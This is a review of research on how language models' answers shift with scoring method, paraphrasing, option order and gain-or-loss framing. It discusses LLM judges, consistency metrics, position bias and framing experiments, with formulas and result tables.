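Conventional scoring of multiple-choice tests often compares the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers and takes the most probable as its choice, ignoring what the model writes. If the template asks for a full sentence, the model may assign every bare option label a low probability, and the comparison may then be a poor guide to the answer it would write. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional score is word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". Hua and colleagues compared such methods with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

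On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also reports a range of 0.17 under the judge. This must be a mistake, because twelve values with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) Using GPT-4o mini as the judge gave almost the same result. Two older models, Llama 2 7B and an early Mistral 7B, also scored much more consistently under a judge, so newer models' better handling of odd prompts doesn't fully explain the improvement.

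Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. For $K$ models, Spearman's rank correlation between two templates is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\left(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_K^2\right)}{K^3 - K},$$

where $d_k$ counts the places that model $k$ moves from one ranking to the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

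| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rank correlation, conventional marking | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
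| SimpleQA | All 7 | – | 0.81 | 88% |

On ARC-Challenge, nearly all the apparent sensitivity came from the marking. The remedy may not need to be a language model, since the conventional marking on MATH already recognised equivalent expressions and gave equally stable rankings. The evidence that marking is responsible is weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the ranking of the four open models often changed between templates even with the language-model judge. The correlation between rankings rises to 0.90 with all seven models, but this may only be because the commercial models are easy to tell apart from the smaller ones.

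### What a stable average can hide

The last column of the table is the most direct evidence against the conclusion that models are robust. On GPQA, Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 24 of the 50 questions, even though people marked the answers and greedy decoding removed most of the randomness. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while this happens, as it does for the offsetting model. Answers may have changed on more questions than this, because a switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't alter the mark. But the result comes from one small model and 50 questions. Some of the instability on MATH may come from the worked examples in the prompt, which differed between templates.

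In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 models on four benchmarks. They reworded the questions themselves, used deterministic decoding, and had several LLM judges mark the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points. Their *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across the versions. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy was the same whether scored on the original wording or on the most common result, yet the mismatch rate was 23%. Some of those mismatches could be changes between a wrong answer and no attempt, which don't affect accuracy. The rest would be correct answers lost and gained in equal numbers.

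To separate losses from gains, Faghih and colleagues also report two directional rates:

$$P(\text{wrong on most versions} \mid \text{right originally}), \qquad P(\text{right on most versions} \mid \text{wrong originally}).$$

The *reliability gap* is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one version minus the share that it gets right in every version. Adding versions automatically widens the gap, so it is only comparable between studies with similar sets of paraphrases.

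Faulty paraphrases can create inconsistency too. Human checkers agreed that 92% of the paraphrases of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, asked exactly the same thing as the original. If errors at that rate were independent, a question with eight paraphrases would have a 47% chance of including at least one that asked something else. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen3 0.6B. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain much of the inconsistency of strong models on this benchmark, but not that of weak ones.

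### Who decides whether two answers match

An LLM judge used in place of rigid marking may itself be inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Hua's group on this point. After subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself, they found that rewording its instructions lowered agreement by 18 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries, 6 when they checked facts and 3 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts, with 20 trials each. In 5 of the 20 pairings of judge and question, the response preferred in most trials changed with the prompt.

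These results don't undermine the ARC-Challenge finding, because comparing a reply with a known correct answer is much easier than rating coherence. Hua's judge matched human markers almost perfectly there, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98. On NarrativeQA, the judge's agreement with human markers was 0.67, and the human markers agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.69. When people disagree about whether two answers match, the measured change rate depends partly on who marks them.

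Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested how well automatic measures reproduce those opinions. They took 100 prompts, had one of three small open models answer each prompt ten times, and asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, on a six-point scale. A prompt's consistency is then the average similarity $s$ over all pairs of its $m$ answers:

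$$C = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} s(r_i, r_j).$$

The wording never changed, so this is consistency under repetition, which *JudgeSense* subtracts as noise. But studies of reworded prompts also require judging whether two answers mean the same thing.

Four standard measures of text similarity correlated with people's ratings of individual pairs of answers at 0.71 to 0.75. Scoring each answer by its average similarity to the other nine worked somewhat better. The best existing measure, which compares numerical representations of sentences, reached 0.81. A combination of 16 statistics based on the model's own word probabilities reached 0.82 without repeated answers. The measures were less accurate on realistic prompts. For Llama's answers, the best measure correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 on reading-comprehension questions but only 0.70 on prompts from real chatbot conversations, where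 the answers were longer and more varied.

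## Experiments that reword or reorder the question

A paraphrase or a new option order adds no information about the answer, so any change of answer beyond random noise is a fault. Early experiments found large changes. In 2022 Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could move a model from near the best published accuracy to no better than guessing. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues varied only separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompts with the same meaning. In a 2024 study that *GYROval* (2026) cites, models lost between 13% and 75% of their performance when multiple-choice options were reordered. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes another early study in which paraphrasing changed which of 20 models ranked highest across 39 tasks. Most of these models are now obsolete, and rigid scoring may have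 exaggerated some of the effects.

Moore and colleagues found in 2024 that models with at least 34 billion parameters answered paraphrases of value-laden questions about as consistently as the 81 people who took the same test. Chat models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Most of the smaller models, but not the larger ones, were also biased towards options in certain positions.

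### Paraphrases in recent tests

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each question, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. On average, about 91% of DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to a question matched its most common answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower.

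These percentages flatter a model that says yes to nearly everything, because its answers often match by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A model that answers at random scores 0. Claude scored 0.67, DeepSeek and Gemini 0.64, and GPT-3.5 and Llama only 0.31, a much wider difference than the raw percentages suggest.

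Some of the remaining inconsistency may be reasonable. One question is whether higher education should be free for students, and its supposed paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone could say yes to the first and no to the second because they support free tuition but don't want the state to pay students' rent.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models weigh protecting a subject against the consequences, reported a more reassuring result. Four models answered each of 262 paraphrased prompts four times, and none showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the subject first. Individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Stricter screening may explain the result, because the study discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected.

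People also write less tidily than the language models that produce most test paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors lowered the accuracy of even the largest models by several points. They found commercial frontier models similarly vulnerable, and suggest that a model's paraphrase might make a question easier by standardising its language. If so, tests that use such paraphrases understate how much models depend on wording in ordinary use.

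The evidence from medicine is weaker than the conclusions drawn from it. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that models can change a diagnosis when the wording changes. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions in their original form, with medical terms replaced by synonyms, and with the sentences restructured. It reports that restructuring reduced accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%. But these figures match its response rate, defined as the share of valid replies, and it gives no separate figures for correct answers. GPT-3.5's response rate fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of about five questions.

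Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". In the paper's worked example, restructuring changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease, which was correct, to fluid on the lungs. That would be a serious failure, but a single example doesn't show how often it happens.

### A questionnaire in 250 orders

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently models describe themselves. Using their PERSIST framework, they asked 25 open models to rate statements such as "Worries a lot" from 1 to 5. The 71 statements came from two personality questionnaires. The researchers presented them in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each.

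PERSIST reorders the questions rather than the options within each question. The order made a difference only when models rated one statement at a time with their earlier ratings still in view. The effect therefore depends on the preceding conversation, including the model's own answers, and may have little to do with a preference for option A.

For each statement, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's ratings across runs. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answered 4 on 90% of runs and 5 on the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.3, so this is modest variation on a typical statement.

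Including conversation history, rather than asking about each statement separately, made the four models with at least 50 billion parameters steadier and the 19 smaller ones much less steady. Only the four large models varied significantly more with paraphrasing than with reordering alone.

Reasoning made the ratings less stable. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more as reasoning effort increased, and those from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning switched on. However, reasoning models perform poorly at a temperature of zero, so this experiment used 0.6, which makes a model choose its words partly at random. A long chain of reasoning involves many more random choices than a single-digit rating does, so sampling may account for some of the added variation.

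### Position, label and the first answer shown

In an ordinary multiple-choice list, the option labelled A is also the first, so a model that chooses it too often may be biased towards the letter or towards the position. The bias may appear on many questions or only a few.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found a way to separate how often order changes the answer from where the changed answers land. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. Suppose a model picks different options in different rotations on a share $c$ of the questions. On the remaining questions, its chosen option appears once under every letter, so those answers are spread evenly. With $K$ options, the share of all answers that fall on a given letter is

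$$f = (1-c)\frac{1}{K} + c\,g,$$

where $g$ is that letter's share of the answers to the changing questions. It follows that

$$\text{SD}(f) = c \times \text{SD}(g),$$

with both standard deviations taken across letters.

Two very different models can therefore have the same overall share of answers on each option. One might change its answer on 40% of four-option questions, and on those questions choose A 30% of the time, B and C 25% each, and D 20%. Another might change its answer on only 10% of questions, but on those choose A 45% of the time, B and C 25% each, and D 5%. If their answers to the remaining questions are spread evenly across the options, both models choose A 27% of the time overall and D 23%.

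In the real models, the share of questions whose answers changed with option order fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The lean towards certain letters followed a general letter preference that Ok and colleagues estimated from separate questions. Dividing out that preference reduced the lean but hardly changed the share of questions with changing answers. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse cut that share by about a third, partly because some answers became consistently wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. Option order alone therefore produces two kinds of inconsistency that respond to different corrections.

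Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included more recent models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answer to every question in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, under the same letter, then repeated the test for the other three letters. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst placements.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
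|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but most of the reduction comes between the smallest model and the next. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect, cutting the average gap across all eight models from 8.0 points to 3.5. This improvement doesn't fully carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

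Reasoning helped here but not in PERSIST, perhaps because exam questions, unlike personality ratings, have a right answer that different lines of reasoning can reach.

Neither of these experiments separates the effect of letters from the effect of position, because the letters stayed in alphabetical order. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) separated them by removing the letters when it asked models to write multiple-choice questions. With letters, Llama models most often made A the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to make it B, and nearly all models underused D. Without letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position across the models. Position therefore matters on its own, and letters partly counteract it, at least when models write questions.

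A 2024 study cited in *GYROval* found that when models answer questions, an option's letter influences their choice more than its position does. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided option D, but its method couldn't show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

Position can also matter in tasks without lettered options. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and had them reply in words. Most models did best when that document came first or last. The gap between the best and worst positions averaged 2.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.0 for Qwen3 1.7B. In the multiple-choice test, by contrast, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first, so the two position effects may have different causes.

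A judge model comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first. *DIAL* (2026) cites research showing that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The usual safeguard is to run every comparison in both orders, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) did, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

This stops the order from deciding the result, but the share of contradictory verdicts is a poor measure of bias towards the first answer. Suppose a judge can't tell two answers apart and picks the first one shown with probability $p$, independently each time. Its verdicts contradict each other if it picks the first answer twice or the second answer twice, which happens with probability

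$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

That is 50% for a judge with no bias and 52% for one that picks the first answer 60% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of contradiction is much more informative:

$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1.$$

It is zero for the unbiased judge and 20 points for the biased one. GPT-3.5 reversed 51% of its verdicts in Chua and colleagues' experiment, and those reversals could therefore reflect either a bias towards one position or guessing.

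### The average wording and the worst one

A model can be reliable under most wordings and still fail badly under a few. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ questions and $k$ wordings, three measures of accuracy are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i,j} y_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst wording} = \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j y_{ij}.$$

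Average accuracy is what a user can expect when picking one of the wordings at random. Worst-wording accuracy is what a developer gets after unluckily building a product around the worst wording, and worst-case accuracy is what remains when an attacker can find the worst wording for each question. If a model gets one of two questions wrong under the first wording and the other wrong under the second, its average and worst-wording accuracy are both 50%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

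In the 2024 work that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9% with its worst prompt and 45 points higher with its best.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary paraphrases, shuffled options and deliberately misleading wordings on the same models. Most were "System One" models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text that a rigid marking scheme could score wrongly.

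The hardest task was to give 500 customer-support tickets a priority from 0 to 4. The prompt says to score urgency as 0, 1 or 2, then add 1 for an angry customer and 1 for a gold or enterprise customer. The table shows the results for the original wording and five ordinary paraphrases. Always giving the most common priority would score 34%.

| Model | Median accuracy | Worst to best wording | How often the top answer changed between wordings |
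|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (hosted) | 87% | 71–95% | 21% |
| Kev 9B | 57% | 48–66% | 34% |
| Kev 4B | 45% | 38–53% | 29% |
| Kev 0.8B | 28% | 24–36% | 35% |
| Laya, English version | 34% | 22–37% | 40% |

Jev changed its answers least often, yet its accuracy had the widest range, 24 points. A model that is mostly guessing can change many answers with little effect on its score, while an accurate model has more correct answers that could become wrong. Which model is most sensitive therefore depends on the measure. Jev's worst-case accuracy can't be higher than 71%, because that was its accuracy under its worst single wording.

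The misleading wordings lowered Jev's accuracy further, but they change the meaning, so they aren't adversarial paraphrases. All three priority prompts omit part of the rule. One shortens the definition of urgency to "0-2" and adds "Most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer." Another doesn't define the difference between urgency 0 and urgency 1. The third replaces the definitions with bare labels such as "informational" and "routine". For the question of whether a customer is angry, one misleading prompt includes a hint that most customers are merely frustrated. A model that answers differently after such a hint may be using new information, even if it is misleading.

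Sharma and colleagues also fixed these wordings in advance and used them for every model. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't find each model's worst case, which would require searching for faithful paraphrases that make that model fail.

Shuffling the options had much less effect, though on an easier task. With six options, an unbiased model should choose the first one about 16.7% of the time. Jev and the Kev models chose it on 17.7–18.0% of trials, and Sharma and colleagues report a statistically significant bias for Jev. If these trials come from the task of routing tickets to the right department, which these models did almost perfectly, the excess may only mean that the correct option came first slightly more often than expected. Laya, which made more routing errors, chose the first option 22–23% of the time, which looks more like a real bias.

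### What makes the answer change

A model's uncertainty is a good predictor of which answers will change. Ok and colleagues looked at the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two options. Given one question whose answer changed with the order and another whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

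Uncertainty may determine whether an answer changes, while biases learned in training may determine what it changes to. That would explain why correcting for a model's letter preference redistributed the changed answers without making them much less common. The prompt can also introduce bias. Adding five worked examples increased Qwen3 1.7B's gap between positions from 15 points to 57, perhaps because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed.

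In PERSIST, models that were less confident in their ratings also tended to vary more, with a correlation of 0.47, but reasoning usually raised their confidence in each rating while making the ratings less stable. Tosato and colleagues conclude that confidence in an individual answer does not capture a deeper instability. A simpler explanation is that the uncertainty is mostly about which argument the model will write. Once it has argued for a rating of 4, little uncertainty remains about the number it will give.

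The effect of ambiguity is harder to isolate. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that high-performing prompts also gave less variable results. Technical terms and explicit instructions seemed to help, and a tool that added them cut variance by up to 40.7% on coding tasks. But high scores leave less room for variation. If answers are either right or wrong, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%. High-performing prompts would therefore give less variable results even if clarity had no separate effect.

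On the ticket task, Jev added the points for angry and high-tier customers correctly, but overrated the urgency of requests where the customer wasn't blocked and no money was at stake. The wordings differ in how much detail they give about what counts as urgent, so some of the inconsistency probably came from how Jev interpreted the rule. Still, the task was clear enough for Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model, to match every label on a sample of 100 tickets.

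### Whether the two kinds of instability fade together

More capable models are usually steadier under both rewording and reordering. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports a survey experiment that tested both on the same models. Larger models were generally more robust, but every model remained sensitive to paraphrases, to the order of the options and to the two combined. Separate studies of rewording and reordering found similar patterns. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing maths problems changed far more results for a tiny Qwen3 model than for GPT-4.1 mini. Across the 41 models Ok and colleagues tested, reordering tended to change fewer answers in the more accurate models.

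Part of that second trend is simple arithmetic. A question whose answer changes across $K$ rotations must produce at least one wrong answer, so with average accuracy $A$,

$$c \leq K(1-A).$$

At 95% accuracy on four-option questions, at most 20% of answers can change. Ok and colleagues found the same trend where this limit had no effect, so the limit doesn't fully explain it.

Instability under reordering and instability under paraphrase don't always fall at the same rate. In PERSIST, larger models were steadier when the statements were reordered, but only the largest models, of which there were just four, became significantly less steady when paraphrases were added. The smaller models already varied so much that paraphrasing may have added little variation. Still, a developer who tested only reordering would have been wrong to assume the same improvement under paraphrase.

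## Experiments that change the framing

Research on framing grew out of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes to fight it. Some participants read that the first programme will certainly save 200 people, while the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Others read that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody will die. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

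Psychologists call this *risky-choice framing*. *Attribute framing* describes a single feature favourably or unfavourably, such as calling beef 75% lean or 25% fat, and involves no gamble. Researchers who study language models also use *presupposing questions*, which suggest an answer for the model to confirm, as in "This treatment works, right?" These questions overlap with pressure because they push the model to agree.

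### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, which let models open information cards, also tested them without cards. The gap in safe choices between gain and loss wording ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. Paraphrases that kept the facts and the frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

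Even the direction of a framing effect can depend on the scenario. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, the most accurate of the models that sorted support tickets. Loss wording raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points in one scenario and lowered it by 11 in an edited version. In the original scenario, Jev took the certain option in all 500 gain trials and 485 of 500 loss trials, so measuring only how often its choice changed would have missed nearly all of the shift.

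### A vote described in two ways

The most dramatic result comes from a voting game. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B. One prompt explained the game from a single voter's point of view and the other from the group's. With 20 trials per model and prompt, models chose B 4.3% of the time with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second.

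Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but the two texts don't specify the same outcomes.

| You choose | Most people choose | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | You survive | Not specified |
| A | B | You survive | You survive |
| B | A | You die | You die |
| B | B | Not specified | You survive |

The first prompt states that A is safe but leaves the reader to infer that B can be, which makes B less attractive. The second states that a majority for B saves everyone but leaves the reader to infer that A is safe, which makes A less attractive. The second prompt also doesn't cover an exact tie. The 64.5-point shift therefore combines a change of framing with a change in the stated facts. Wang and Zhang also used only one wording of each version, so they couldn't measure how much the answers would change if a prompt were reworded with the same framing.

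With thinking enabled, models chose B 0.3% of the time with the first prompt and 25.4% with the second. Without thinking, they chose it 5.4% and 81.1% of the time. Reasoning may have helped models work out that A was safe in both versions, but the answers with and without thinking could also come from different mixes of models.

### Advice about the same odds

Prompts about a single uncertain outcome can avoid such gaps, because an 80% chance of success is the same as a 20% chance of not succeeding. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each asked whether to take some step, such as starting a treatment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good result. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. The models' recommendations differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases,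 but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%.

Loss wording mostly made the advice more cautious. Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording, and 681 went from yes to uncertain, together making up 92%. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions about equally often. The researchers also tested three of the models again with hand-written conversational versions, and loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by the same amount as before, 0.36 on a five-point scale. This makes it less likely that the effect came from an accident of the template's wording.

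Reasoning models changed their advice too, at a rate of 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63% for GPT-4o mini. In contrast, Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and found that reasoning models were insensitive to the framing of gambles. The results may differ because a gamble prompts a calculation that gives the same result in both frames, while advice requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

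Whether positive or negative wording produces more social bias can depend on the task. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) measured this bias in eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "unknown", bias was about twice as large when the question was framed negatively. On open-ended prompts about stereotypes, all eight models gave harmful replies more often to the positive version. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 8.8% for the positive version and 3.5% for the negative. Lim and colleagues suggest that positive wording makes a harmful stereotype harder to recognise. However, some of their pairs make different claims. "Men are more rational than women" isn't equivalent to "women are more emotional than men", because a person can be both rational and emotional.

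### Questions that name an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned each of several hundred legal, financial and medical cases into dozens of questions about the same facts. For someone planning to sue a shop, the questions included "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and versions that named a wrong category, such as consumer law. Nine open models averaged 52–61% accuracy on the yes/no questions, but none answered every version correctly for any case. On multiple-choice questions, they averaged 48–60% and answered every version correctly for 1.4–35.2% of cases.

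The 0% result is weaker evidence than it appears. Each yes/no case had about 63 versions, so an independent 5% error rate on each version would leave only 4% of cases correct in every version. A "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "No, it isn't."

The marking scheme penalises some consistent answers. In a published example, the expected answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes, but becomes no when the question adds "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". A model that answered yes both times would be marked wrong on the second version.

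The multiple-choice questions avoid negation and provide better evidence. They can also be used to check whether rewording matters, because Kim and colleagues phrased each framing in three ways: "Is this A?", "This is A, correct?" and "This is A, right?" The table shows accuracy on the simplest versions, which name an option but give no reason for it.

| Model | Right option named: average | Right option named: all three phrasings correct | Wrong option named: average | Wrong option named: all three phrasings correct |
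|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 83.8% | 29.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 77.8% | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 67.2% | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.1% |

Requiring success on all three phrasings lowered the scores by 3 to 8 points. Naming a wrong option instead of the right one lowered accuracy by 60 points for Gemma 3 4B, but by only 6 for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller models' accuracy therefore depended far more on which option the question named than on how it was phrased. But the three phrasings are very similar, and a freer paraphrase might have caused more errors.

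Errors also clustered in particular cases. If errors had been independent, models would have answered every multiple-choice version correctly in fewer than one case in a million. Actual scores were much higher, so models answered some cases reliably however the question was framed.

### Separating framing from rewording

The gain and loss versions of a question differ in wording as well as frame. If a model answers them differently, the frame may be responsible, but the model might also have changed its answer after any rewording, or if asked the same question again. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to compare how often answers change when the prompt is repeated exactly, when it is paraphrased in the same frame, and when the frame changes.

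Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, show how much the conclusion can depend on the baseline. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials, then asked positive and negative questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" To avoid the ambiguity of yes and no, they had another model classify the effect described in each reply as an increase, a decrease or no change in a medical outcome, or as uncertain.

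Replies to opposite framings agreed 72.0% of the time, while two replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. About 85% of the disagreement between opposite framings (23.8 of 28.0 percentage points) would therefore have been there without any change of framing.

The models answered the identical question twice, so this baseline measures sampling noise but not the effect of rewording. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the negative framing or from the change of words alone. Yun and colleagues wrote technical and plain-language versions of some questions, and found that framing had a similar effect in both. Comparing the answers between the two styles would have measured the effect of rewording without a change in framing.

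They also repeated only the positive question. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the probabilities of answer $a$ under the positive and negative versions. Two replies to the positive question agree with probability $\sum_a p_a^2$, two replies to the negative question with probability $\sum_a q_a^2$, and one reply to each with probability $\sum_a p_a q_a$. Averaging the two baselines gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_a p_a^2 + \sum_a q_a^2\right) - \sum_a p_a q_a = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2,$$

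which is zero only when the two versions produce the same distribution of answers. Suppose a model says that a treatment works 90% of the time after the positive question and 70% after the negative one. Agreement is 82% within the positive version, 58% within the negative version and 66% between them. Against the positive baseline alone, framing seems to cost 16 points of agreement. Against the average of the two, it costs 4.

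Here too, a large effect can lower agreement only slightly. A 20-point change in the model's answers reduces it by just 4 points. Yun and colleagues' result therefore shows that the raw disagreement rate greatly exaggerates how often framing was the cause, but it doesn't show that framing hardly mattered.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models dilemmas about morality, medicine, law and personal obligations. They compared each change of frame with a paraphrase that kept the original frame, a control that the patient study lacks. One kind of reframing emphasised different values, changing "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". The others made consequences seem nearer or further away, or described an action more vividly.

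The table shows how often answers disagreed. The figures for Hwang and colleagues' tests are averages across the three models, and the advice figures come from the three models that answered the conversational prompts.

| Test | Identical prompt | Paraphrase in the same frame | Changed frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient questions | 23.8% | – | 28.0% |
| Advice about the same odds | 7.1% | – | 34.3% |
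| Different values emphasised | – | 20.3% | 41.1% |
| Different time horizon | – | 19.7% | 30.4% |
| More vivid description | – | 14.6% | 13.3% |

Compared with the paraphrases, the 13.3% for vivid descriptions looks like ordinary sensitivity to wording, though without that comparison it would look like a framing effect. Emphasising different values had a much larger effect than paraphrasing, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because Hwang and colleagues designed each new frame to favour the option the model had originally rejected, whereas the paraphrases didn't favour either option. Calling a harmful ideology a contested idea also changes more than the emphasis.

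A fair control should also change about as much of the text as the new frame does. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) examined how models respond to two conflicting instructions. Reframing the conflict changed the distribution of responses by an average of 0.283, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), while paraphrasing changed it by only 0.032. But the paraphrases altered only the phrase that joined the two instructions.

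### Frames that carry information

A model may reasonably respond differently to two frames, even when the difference exceeds the effect of paraphrase, if the speaker's choice of frame hints at something. A surgeon who emphasises deaths, for example, may be hinting that the operation is risky. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from *information equivalence*. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. A model trained on human writing could have learned to make such inferences. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that participants often don't think it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that hearing the arguments on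 both sides has little effect on their views.

Fisher, writing on rational choice theory, adds that people may not be irrational if they don't realise that two descriptions are equivalent. That excuses only some of the models' inconsistency. When Zhang and colleagues told models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them, recommendations still changed in 22.8% of cases, down from 34.2%.

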